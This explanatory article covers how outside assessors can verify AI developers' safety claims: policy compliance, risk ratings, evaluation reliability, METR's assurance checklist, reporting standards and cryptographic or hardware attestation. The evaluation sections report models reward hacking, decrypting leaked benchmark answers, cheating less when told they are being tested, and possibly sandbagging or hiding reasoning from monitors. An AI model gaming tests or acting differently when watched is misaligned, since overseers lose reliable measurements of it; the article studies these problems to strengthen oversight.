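Checking a claim that a company followed its own safety policy looks much more like ordinary compliance work. The policy supplies the criteria, and a missing test or a late review would show that the claim is false. Vague terms in the policy cause trouble, but the larger problem is the neutrality of the criteria, because the company wrote the policy and can change it. Anthropic reworded its thresholds for automated AI research and novel weapons in the August report. Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems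 harmless, a leading AI company will modify the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. An assessor should at least name the version of the policy in force on the date of the decision and list what had changed since the last report.

A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, is also about the organisation. It covers matters such as governance structures, policies, documentation and risk management. It would count against the certificate if nobody carried out the risk reviews that the procedures require, but a hiring model that turned away qualified women would not by itself show that the certificate was wrong. Brown gives the example of a company that has excellent governance documents but deploys a biased hiring model.

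An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is still useful evidence, because a company that manages AI carefully is probably less likely to release a faulty model, just as good internal controls make errors in the accounts less likely. In the earlier formula, the certificate may lower *p*, the chance of a problem before anyone checks the model. But it is not a check of the model itself, so a supplier cannot show that a model is safe by presenting the certificate alone.

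### Overall risk

Claims that a catastrophe is unlikely matter most and have the weakest criteria. In the summary of its February report, Anthropic rated its four risks "very low", "very low but not negligible" (twice) and "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". It attached no numbers to these phrases, so one reader might take "low" to mean 1 in 20 and another 1 in 10,000. The company also assesses risk in two ways. One is how much risk its models add to that from other developers' models, and the other is how much risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices. Anyone quoting a rating needs to know which kind of risk it describes.

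Experience is a poor test of such claims. Suppose a reader thinks the yearly chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1% or 10%, and a year passes without one. That outcome has a probability of 99% under the first estimate and 90% under the second, so the reader's confidence in the lower figure should rise only from 50% to about 52%.

Completeness is also hard to establish, because an unlisted danger can make the conclusion wrong. Anthropic analyses eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe and claims that this is sufficient. Mowshowitz disagrees, arguing that a company that has prepared for eight listed dangers has learned little about how it would cope with an unexpected one.

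Two assessors can also agree on the rating for different reasons. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If they are right, a more capable model could make the rating false even if every safeguard stays in place.

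### Whether to verify claims or produce evidence first

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Her argument is about the risk of losing control of AI, which there is no settled way to measure. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. The companies' claims are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to cleanly verify or disprove, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions.

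Cotra therefore wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more evidence before anyone concentrates on verification. Investigators would form hypotheses about the risk, look for ways to test them and publish as much of the evidence as they can. Competitors could then copy methods that work. They mostly learn about such methods from public documents, because sharing them privately is legally and socially awkward. Scientists outside the companies could join the debate about standards. Readers could also tell rigorous evaluators from friendly ones, which is hard to do from an overall verdict alone.

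Brown agrees that something important is missing but thinks the framework for assurance already exists. ISAE 3000 covers independence, evidence and the form of the report, and Brown thinks the AI field should stop reinventing them. In Brown's view, the field lacks suitable criteria, guidance on systems whose outputs vary from run to run, and people who understand both assurance and machine learning.

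Brown's main evidence is the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires independent audits of the largest online platforms, including the algorithms that recommend and moderate content. The European Commission modelled the audits on ISAE 3000 and required reasonable assurance. The audit firms could assess procedure, such as whether a platform had a process for managing risk. They struggled to assess how the algorithms behaved, because hardly any criteria existed for that and each firm had to develop its own. Brown thinks the framework worked and blames the lack of criteria. The audits also support Cotra, because an opinion based on one firm's own criteria is hard to compare with another's.

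Brown and Cotra both have an interest in the outcome. Brown's firm, BABL AI, sells audits and certifies auditors, and it lobbied for the Commission's approach. Cotra's employer carries out investigations of the kind she recommends.

Brown is right about records, many measurements and most claims about conduct. Assessors can check whether a company ran a test without any new science, and refusing to report on a vague claim gives the company a reason to write a more precise one. Cotra has the stronger case on dispositions and overall risk. A formal opinion on whether a model has hidden aims, based on criteria that few researchers trust, would mostly make a guess look authoritative. Publishing a standard test too early could also encourage companies to train their models to pass it.

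Readers still need a conclusion when the evidence is published. The August Risk Report is 186 pages long, and most customers and legislators will not read it or weigh its arguments. METR's reviews suggest a workable compromise. In May, METR reported that the evidence Anthropic offered did not support the conclusion that the risk was very low. It could report this without settled criteria for the risk itself, and it neither verified nor disproved the conclusion.

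### A prototype from Carnegie Mellon

In January 2026, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University released a prototype that tries to fill the gap with a general set of criteria. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, have the assessor interview everyone from executives to end-users and people the system affects, and collect data, code and documents. The assessor then grades each stage of the system's life, from the decision to use AI through to monitoring. Each topic gets one grade for the process and another for the outcome: lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading. From these grades, the assessor gives the whole system one of four ratings:

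1. The assessor did not have enough access to evaluate it.
2. Access was adequate, but the system falls short of baseline expectations.
3. The system meets the baseline, but there is no evidence that it meets best practice.
4. The system meets best practice and state-of-the-art standards.

The first rating works like an auditor's disclaimer, which is good because a company that withholds information cannot pass by default. The other ratings describe general quality, so a reader cannot use them to check whether a particular claim, such as an accuracy figure in a sales brochure, is true. The researchers drew the criteria partly from earlier tools and partly from their own experience of building AI systems, so another team might set a different baseline.

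They tried the method on two systems. The first was a tool for tagging business documents that a large private firm had already retired, and they interviewed four of the firm's employees. The second was a tool to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. It was still in testing, and they interviewed seven people. They also gave six experts a ten-minute presentation and asked for their views. They report early evidence that the method is sound and comprehensive, works in different kinds of organisation and finds problems specific to each system. They also found that assessors need flexibility and that the timing of an assessment matters.

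This evidence is thin, and the researchers call it exploratory. They ran both trials themselves, used the first to help write the grading scheme, and found the experts through their own contacts and referrals. The method calls for interviews with people affected by the system, such as applicants for housing, but neither trial included any. The researchers write that finding out whether the method improves AI systems would require a randomised study over several years. Both systems had narrow, well-defined jobs, so the trials provide no evidence on whether the method could handle a claim that a general-purpose model has no hidden aims.

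## How much assurance an evaluation result can carry

Test results are among the easier AI claims to check, but readers often conclude more from them than an assessor can confirm. Suppose a company reports that its new model tried 60 times to break into a practice computer network and never succeeded. A customer concludes from this that the model can't help anyone hack a real business.

The customer is right only if three things are true. The company must have run the test as it described. The model must have failed all 60 times under the stated scoring rule. And the failures must mean what the customer thinks they mean.

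In an invented example, an assessor might be 99% sure that the evaluation run was sound, 95% sure that the number is right if the run was sound, and 70% sure of what the number means if both hold. Multiplying these figures gives only 66% confidence in the customer's conclusion, which depends on all three. The meaning is the hardest part because logs can record what happened in 60 attempts, but not the attempts a more skilful tester would have made.

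### Checking the run

The assessor gets the complete logs and compares the model version, dates, prompts, tools and time limits with the company's description. They also count every attempt that started, in case the company left some out. With good access, this work can support reasonable assurance. Cryptographic proofs may eventually make it easier to show which model produced the logs.

A common problem is that developers keep changing a model until shortly before release. METR received an early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. On 11 November OpenAI told METR that the newer version was final. The next day OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that version and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR collected its main results after the warning and sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. If METR had finished on 10 November,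 its results might have been wrong even though its logs were genuine.

The gap can also be longer. METR's (2026) summary for Claude Mythos 5.2, published on 9 November, gives observations from 23 September about a snapshot that METR elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early". Anyone relying on the summary needs to know what Anthropic changed in the meantime.

An evaluation result depends on the model's settings as well as its version. OpenAI explains in its GPT-5 system card that it tested for dangerous capabilities at a higher "verbosity" than customers could select, which is sensible for finding out the most a model can do. But it used the default setting for the coding score in its launch announcement, so the two documents describe different set-ups.

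### Checking the number

The assessor recalculates the score from the logs and reruns a sample of the attempts. If the model's true success rate is 20%, ten reruns have an 89% chance of producing at least one success. At 5%, the chance is only 40%. A small rerun will therefore usually catch a large error in the reported score but often miss a small one.

The assessor also has to check the scoring. Some tasks are impossible because a file is missing or the instructions are ambiguous. Models also sometimes exploit a bug in the test or use a method the task forbids, which is often called *reward hacking*.

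METR's main measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR used an AI monitor to search 385 attempts for cheating. The monitor flagged 27, and staff confirmed 14. METR also found seven tasks that seemed to be broken. Its estimate depended on how it treated both:

| Treatment | Time horizon |
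|---|---|
| Cheating counts as failure | 2 h 42 min |
| Cheating counts as failure, broken tasks removed | 3 h 28 min |
| Cheating counts as success | 3 h 50 min |
| Cheating counts as success, broken tasks removed | 5 h 15 min |

METR could still reach a conclusion because it thought even 20 hours would be too short for the dangers it was studying, such as AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold. When a score depends on a judgement like this, an assessor should report the alternatives and show whether the conclusion holds under all of them.

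In June 2026, METR's estimate of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

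That was the right decision. Counting cheating as failure may underrate a model that might have been able to do the task honestly, while counting it as success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This is reasonable evidence, but it is weaker than a measurement, and some of it came from the company under assessment.

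### What 60 failures can show

Now suppose the run and the number are both sound. If a model's true success rate is *r*, the chance that it fails all of *n* independent attempts is (1 − r)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *r* that makes this chance 5%:

**upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

If a model fails all 60 attempts at a task, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is 4.9%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a close approximation, 5%. A model with a success rate above the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of failing every time. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 4.9%, since that also depends on what was plausible before the test.

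Much lower rates easily escape notice:

| Attempts, all failures | 95% upper bound | Chance of this result if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17% | 98% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 97% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 94% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 74% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

A success rate of 0.1% may still be dangerous. If each attempt costs $5, an attacker can expect to pay about $5,000 for one success, and one may be enough. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) therefore suggests that evaluators consider reporting the expected cost of a success as well as the success rate.

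A clean result should change a reader's mind more when *d*, the chance that a check would find a problem in the earlier formula, is higher. Sixty attempts have a 95% chance of revealing a 5% success rate but only a 6% chance of revealing a 0.1% rate. Suppose a reader starts with a 20% belief that the model has the 5% rate, and otherwise thinks it cannot succeed at all. If all sixty attempts fail, that belief should fall to about 1%. If the suspected rate were 0.1%, the belief should fall only to 19%.

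A model that fails every attempt at a task may succeed if given a few more. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, it reported that the model had failed all 16 attempts at a simple hacking exercise. For the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI ran 30 attempts and ChatGPT agent succeeded once. If the true success rate is one in 30, 16 attempts would all fail 58% of the time. The earlier test was too small to rule out a rate like this, so the later success doesn't necessarily mean OpenAI had made a mistake.

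The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. METR ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ten times on each of three scenarios that tempted it to do something harmful, and it never did. Treating these as 30 similar attempts gives an upper bound of 9.5% on the chance of harmful behavior. If that chance differs between scenarios, each scenario has only ten attempts and the bound for each is 26%. Neither bound applies to scenarios METR did not run.

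### Prompts, tools and effort

Even the 4.9% bound applies only to the prompts, tools and effort that the company used. Suppose the model in the hacking exercise always ran out of time just before finishing. It would fail 6,000 attempts as reliably as 60, and the upper bound would fall to 0.05%. With twice as much time, it might succeed in half its attempts. More attempts make the estimate more precise for the set-up tested, but they don't put an upper bound on the success rate with a better one.

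*Elicitation* is a tester's effort to bring out the most a model can do. Much of it goes into the *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools, keeps track of its work and lets it try again after an error. OpenAI cites a hacking test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (small chunks of text) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. OpenAI advises calling such a score a lower bound on what the model can do.

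The GPT-5 system card contains an example of a suspicious failure. The main model, gpt-5-thinking, could not complete any of the hacking exercises without hints, but a smaller version, gpt-5-thinking-mini, completed one of them twice in 30 attempts. OpenAI thought this was probably because the main model usually worked for a shorter time. If so, its failures partly reflect how long it worked, and an assessor should find a way to make it continue before concluding that it lacks the ability.

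An assessor tests the inference by trying to make the model succeed. They raise the budget, improve the tools, give hints and read failed attempts to see what went wrong. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget up to then, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. It also tried OpenAI's own Codex harness, which did significantly worse than METR's on these tasks. These results are good evidence that there was no easy way to improve the model's performance, although someone could still find a better method later.

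OpenAI now asks outside evaluators to run at least a baseline test in Codex. This is a helpful minimum because many customers use Codex, but METR's experience shows that the developer's harness isn't always the strongest.

The tests also need to be hard enough to show the limits of what a model can do. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's capabilities. It judged the model probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, but again had to draw on trends and a little information from Anthropic. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's tests of public models and said that capabilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure".

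The format of a question can hide a difference between models. OpenAI reported that o1 and o3 both scored 59% on a virology test that asked for one correct answer to each question. The test's creators later asked both models to identify every correct answer, which is harder, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Someone who saw only the 59% scores would have thought that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

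### Leaked answers and recognised tests

Problems with a test can push the score in either direction, and it matters which one. The usual effects on a test of ability are:

| Problem | Effect on the score | What an assessor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | Too low | Increase the budget and improve the tools |
| The model refuses to help | Too low | Count refusals and test a version without safeguards |
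| Broken tasks | Usually too low | Have a skilled person complete them |
| *Sandbagging* (the model underperforms on purpose) | Too low | Read its reasoning and vary what it stands to gain |
| *Contamination* (the model has seen or can find the answers) | Too high | Write new tasks and keep them private |
| Cheating that counts as success | Too high | Review the successful attempts |

The customer worried about hacking should care most about the problems that make scores too low. Contamination and cheating usually make a model look more capable, so they are unlikely to explain 60 failures. They matter much more to a customer who wants the model because it scored 90% on a coding test.

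Contamination used to mean mainly that test answers had ended up in a model's training data. Models that can search the web may also find the answers during the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes leaked answers to a web-research test, and cases in which the model identified the test and decrypted the answers. Encryption therefore doesn't protect a test if the model can get both the file and the key.

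There is now some evidence for the earlier worry that a model may behave better when it suspects a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong user peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts. When peralice added a line to the prompt saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

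This result comes from a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If it holds up, a company could truthfully report a 7% cheating rate for a model that cheats five times as often when it doesn't know about the test. An assessor should run the test with and without clues about the test and report both rates.

Sandbagging is harder to rule out because the evidence would be successes that are absent from the results. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might cause developers to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered correctly, which is reassuring. But in 52% of these samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in the control version. It may have answered honestly because it recognised the test.

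Another method is to search the model's *reasoning traces*, the text it writes while working on a problem. METR's monitor flagged seven of 51 traces from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for possible sandbagging, and staff judged all seven to be false alarms. With a perfect monitor, finding no sandbagging in 51 traces would give an upper bound of 5.7% on the share of traces that contain it. METR's monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples, which raises the bound to about 7% if real sandbagging is no harder to spot than those examples. Searching more traces would not catch a model that had learned to keep signs of sandbagging out of them.

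### METR's assurance checklist for GPT-5

Whether a model has learned to do that depends on how the developer trained it, so METR had to ask OpenAI about GPT-5's training. METR spent three weeks evaluating the model before OpenAI released it in August 2025. It tentatively concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, strategically mislead researchers about its abilities, or survive on its own outside human control. METR thought this would probably remain true after some further development.

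GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours 15 minutes, far too short for any of these dangers. But METR had not taken rigorous precautions against sandbagging, so a sufficiently capable model could have faked the result. METR thought this would require an unlikely jump in capabilities, or reasoning traces that no longer reflected how the model was really reasoning. It sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist" to find out whether there was any reason to expect either. OpenAI summarises part of the exchange:

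| What METR needed to be true | Examples of what OpenAI stated |
|---|---|
| Training had not encouraged GPT-5 to hide information or mislead the evaluators | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning |
| GPT-5 was not much better than earlier models at sandbagging or sabotaging research | Its capabilities fitted the trend, and OpenAI had no particular reason to think its reasoning was harder to monitor than METR assumed |
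| METR's results matched what OpenAI's researchers knew | OpenAI knew of no evidence that contradicted them, and of no technique or internal tool that drastically improved performance |

These statements served the same purpose as the written representations that managers give a financial auditor. METR's monitor had searched 789 GPT-5 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. If OpenAI had trained the model to hide reasoning that revealed sandbagging, that search would have provided very little assurance. The time horizon estimate would also have been far too low if OpenAI had a tool that made the model ten times more effective.

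METR wrote in its *Progress Report* (2025) that OpenAI's answers to the checklist had increased its confidence that the results were not misleading. That is reasonable, because OpenAI knew things about the model's training that no test could reveal. But the answers were still the company's own claims. When METR used a longer version of the checklist for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, it said it had not independently verified OpenAI's answers and was assuming they were true.

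A financial auditor would look for evidence behind the important answers. With enough access, an AI assessor could do the same, for example by reading the training code to see whether OpenAI had rewarded or penalised the model for what it wrote in its reasoning traces. The statement that OpenAI knew of no contrary evidence is harder to check, because it depends on whom OpenAI asked. The assessor could interview several researchers separately and ask for the results of unpublished tests.

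Lucas Sato, who works at METR, said the public version of METR's report leaves out additional details and specific language from the checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR had given OpenAI. Sato said METR's redactions did not affect its conclusions or tone.

Readers may still want the exact wording of the answers. According to OpenAI's summary of the GPT-5 answers, it knew of no technique or tool that would drastically improve performance. According to METR's summary for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI had shared any that it knew of, which could be true even if OpenAI knew of several. Because both are summaries, the difference may be accidental, but only someone with the original answers can tell.

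METR still relies heavily on company information. According to METR (2026), its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 rested primarily on earlier trends and on material from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR ran only a few tests of its own. Redactions have also grown. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where they are relying on its judgement.

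### What a report should disclose

Reporting rules cannot make a weak test strong, but good disclosure lets readers judge how much a result supports. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting template that focuses on the circumstances of an evaluation. Evaluators would disclose who they are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. They would also justify their methods and state their assumptions and limitations.

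The researchers used this template to score 20 reports from 2023 to 2025, giving each item 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for comprehensive information. The average was 1.25 for what was tested, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for how the company chose and paid the evaluators. The scores measure disclosure, not quality, so a report could get full marks for review by explaining why there had been none.

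*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) covers the test itself in more detail. Its standard applies to question-and-answer tests of chemical and biological knowledge. Companies should report details such as a sample question, the exact model version, the active safeguards, the elicitation methods, the number of runs and the performance of human experts. They should also report what result would have changed their conclusion and whether they decided this in advance. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the company can show it to an independent party and publish that party's statement instead.

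*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were partly met by at least one report and seven were met by none. No report included a sample question, full details of elicitation, or specific conditions that would have proved its conclusions wrong. Without the elicitation details, a reader cannot tell whether a low score reflects the model's lack of ability or the tester's failure to elicit it.

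The study also shows how much one missing comparison can matter. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. (On the virology test, the experts had taken a harder version.)

All three people who wrote the study had helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that the grading involved some subjective judgement. They also chose companies that were already among the most open. To limit their own influence, they had most tests graded separately by two analysts and let the companies challenge the results. The reports date from spring 2025, before STREAM existed, so they show what companies left out without a standard, but not whether STREAM has improved anything.

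OpenAI's playbook, published in May 2026, deals with matching the test to the claim:

| Claim | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| The model can or cannot do something | The strongest realistic set-up, with the tools and budget that a capable user would have |
| One model is better than another | The same tasks, scoring and budget for both, with the same harness or a fixed set of harnesses |
| The safeguards are strong enough | The strongest realistic attack by the type of attacker in question, within a stated budget |

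OpenAI also asks evaluators to disclose the budget, the harness and how they checked for cheating, refusals, contamination and sandbagging. This is good advice, and OpenAI has an interest in it, because bad outside tests can make its models look weak or dangerous. The playbook does not try to settle how to test for misalignment, where it causes the most trouble if a model recognises that it is being tested.

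A standard set-up may be fair for comparing two models but too weak to show that either is safe. For example, the 60-attempt hacking test could provide strong evidence that this year's model is no better at hacking than last year's, but only weak evidence that neither can break into a real network.

Evaluators can also help by stating which claims they did not test. METR (2026) explains in its summary for Claude Opus 5.5 that it used five tasks over ten business days, did not aim to verify that Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policies, and did not assess the model's alignment. Citing this work as proof of compliance would contradict METR's own description of it.

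### One result in three wordings

Suppose the company asks an assessor to report on the hacking test. The company claims in writing that Model M did not complete the exercise in any of 60 attempts between 1 and 5 June under Protocol 3, a public document that specifies the prompts, tools, budget and scoring.

The findings from agreed-upon procedures might read:

> We compared the fingerprint of the tested model file with the one in the company's release record, and they matched. We read the logs of 60 attempts and found none marked as a success. We repeated 10 attempts under Protocol 3, and none succeeded. We express no opinion or conclusion. Additional procedures might have revealed other matters.

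For limited assurance, the assessor might interview the testers, compare the result with the model's scores on similar exercises, and investigate anything that looks odd, such as an attempt that ended after a few seconds. The conclusion might read:

> Based on the work described in this report, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the company's statement about the 60 attempts is not fairly stated, in all material respects, in accordance with Protocol 3.

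For reasonable assurance, the assessor would search the computing records for attempts missing from the logs, feed the scoring software known successes to see whether it recognises them, and have a skilled person complete the exercise to prove that it is possible. They would also rerun enough attempts themselves to expose a material error. The conclusion might then read:

> In our opinion, the company's statement that Model M completed none of 60 attempts between 1 and 5 June is fairly stated, in all material respects, in accordance with Protocol 3.

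The assessor's opinion covers the evaluation run and the resulting number. The assessor could be almost certain of that opinion without knowing whether the model could help someone hack a real business, which is what the customer wanted to know. The report should therefore give the 4.9% bound beside the opinion, along with the budget and tools used to obtain it.

The company could come closer to answering the customer's question by making a more ambitious claim. For example, it could state that a team of five experienced hackers with a budget of $100,000 spent 400 hours trying to get the model to complete ten realistic exercises, and that the model completed none. An assessor could examine that claim too, and it would be much more informative. The customer would still have to judge whether a real attacker might be more skilful or spend more.

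## What hardware and cryptographic attestation can prove about a model

An assessor who recalculates a score from a company's logs still has to trust that the logs are genuine and came from the model the company named. Engineers have developed two ways to reduce the need for that trust, one using a special chip and the other using cryptography.

Hardware and cryptographic attestation both start with a fingerprint of the model. A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training, often hundreds of billions of them. A hash function, like those in the exchanges' proofs of reserves, turns the weights into one short string, which serves as the fingerprint. A company can publish the fingerprint without revealing the model, and can't later pass off a different model under the same fingerprint.

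### Trusted hardware

A *trusted execution environment*, or enclave, is a sealed-off part of a computer. The machine's owner can switch it off but should not be able to read its memory or change what it does. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to test a model inside one:

1. The assessor and a regulator agree on the test questions and on the code that will run and score the test.
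2. The enclave starts. The chip takes a fingerprint of the software that has loaded and signs it with a secret key that nobody can extract.
3. The company and the assessor check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the published software. If everything matches, the company sends its model and the assessor sends the questions and code, encrypted so that only this enclave can open them.
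4. The enclave takes fingerprints of what it received, runs the test and calculates a score.
5. The chip signs a statement that links the score to the fingerprints of the model, code and questions, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.

The assessor tests the model without seeing its weights or showing the company the questions. Customers can later use the model in another enclave, which first checks the model's fingerprint against the log. Each reply then comes with a signed statement of which model produced it and that model's score.

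The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, using a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic replies. These enclaves could not use a graphics processor (GPU), the chip that normally runs AI models, so the model produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a GPU.

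Schnabl and colleagues put the cost of using the enclave at 2.2 times that of an ordinary processor and 21.7 times that of a GPU, but the second figure seems to leave out the added cost of the enclave. At the paper's prices, 100,000 tokens cost $0.12 on the GPU and $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times as much. They expect enclaves on newer GPUs to bring the overhead down to as little as five times.

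Fitting the model into the enclave also required compressing it. The design can attest that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. On the general-knowledge test, the compressed model scored 51.4% in the enclave, while the full model scored 58.9% on the GPU with a different context size. Anyone relying on a test of the compressed model needs separate evidence that the result applies to the full model.

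The guarantee also depends on the security of the chip. Researchers have found several kinds of weakness in trusted hardware, including ways to infer secrets from patterns in a chip's activity. Readers can reject attestations from a flawed version only after someone has found the flaw. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that NVIDIA excludes "Sophisticated Physical attacks" from what its H100 enclaves protect against. This is a serious gap if the company under assessment owns the data centre, because its staff have unlimited time with the chip, so an assessor should prefer a machine that the company doesn't control.

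Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on chips from several vendors, so that readers can choose which vendor to trust. But a single compromised chip could then leak the weights or the questions.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

The mathematical method does not depend on a trusted chip. Running a model, which engineers call *inference*, is a long series of simple calculations. The company first publishes a commitment to its weights, which works like the fingerprint. It then runs the model on an input and encodes the whole calculation so that one false step would corrupt much of the encoding. A checker can therefore catch a false step by inspecting a few random places. The company can't prepare those places in advance, because a hash of the encoding determines where they are. The proof shows that the committed weights produced the output, without revealing the weights.

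*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to benchmark scores. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that needs no back-and-forth between the two sides. In this system, the company proves each answer separately and then bundles the proofs into an "evaluation attestation". Anyone can add up the score and check that every answer came from weights with the same fingerprint.

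The simplest bundle reveals all the model's answers, which a competitor could use to train a copy. The company can instead add a further proof that reveals only the score, but readers then can't examine the individual answers. South and colleagues give the example of facial recognition, where those answers might reveal that a model with good overall accuracy does much better on white and male faces.

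They demonstrated the system on small models, such as classifiers of handwritten digits and a small language model. Proofs for anything larger were too slow. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, such proofs have historically taken many orders of magnitude longer than inference.

South and colleagues proposed that the company reply to customers immediately and prove a reply only if somebody challenges it. If the company secretly uses another model for 5% of its replies, 60 random challenges have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, the same odds as for the 60 hacking attempts. This works only if the company can't predict which replies customers will challenge. The company must also be able to reproduce a reply closely enough to prove it, which is harder for models that answer with some randomness.

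*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check a model's calculation by sampling its steps. The company records the steps in a Merkle tree, the structure that exchanges use for customers' balances, and reveals a random selection of them. On a model with 7 billion weights, this cut the proving time from minutes to milliseconds. The guarantee is weaker, because a sample can miss a change that affects only a few steps.

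### FlashProve

In November 2026, Anthropic and researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare released FlashProve, a much faster system for full proofs. According to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), it addresses the problem that users can't check whether a routing service has secretly swapped in another model to save money, or whether an attacker has tampered with the replies.

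The team tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion of them for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the main figures:

| Step | Time or size |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |
| Proving | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 GPU |
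| Proof | 18.78 MB for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Checking | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one |
| Overhead | 72 to 94 times the GPU time of ordinary inference |

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that only one previous system had done this with Maverick, and that it took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve takes about nine seconds per 1,000 tokens at its top speed, which it reaches only with batches of requests. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that a batch of 24 requests takes nearly four minutes, while a single request runs at about 17 tokens a second, so its proof takes about a minute.

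Proving every reply would still take far too much computation for most services. Proving 1% of replies would add 72% to 94% to GPU time, and proving 0.1% would add 7% to 9%. The lower rate could be practical when combined with random challenges, and a large service would still produce thousands of proofs a day.

The more restrictive limit is length, since FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens per request. That is enough for a multiple-choice question but not for a hacking exercise that runs to millions of tokens. The team demonstrated FlashProve on Meta's public model, not on Claude, and Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress".

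Software mistakes could also undermine the proof, as they did at several crypto exchanges. Claude helped write FlashProve, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's choices can be hard to audit. The team therefore used Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof, to prove that the protocol rejects false statements and keeps the weights secret. They wrote one checking program in Lean and a faster one in C++, and the two agreed on every test proof.

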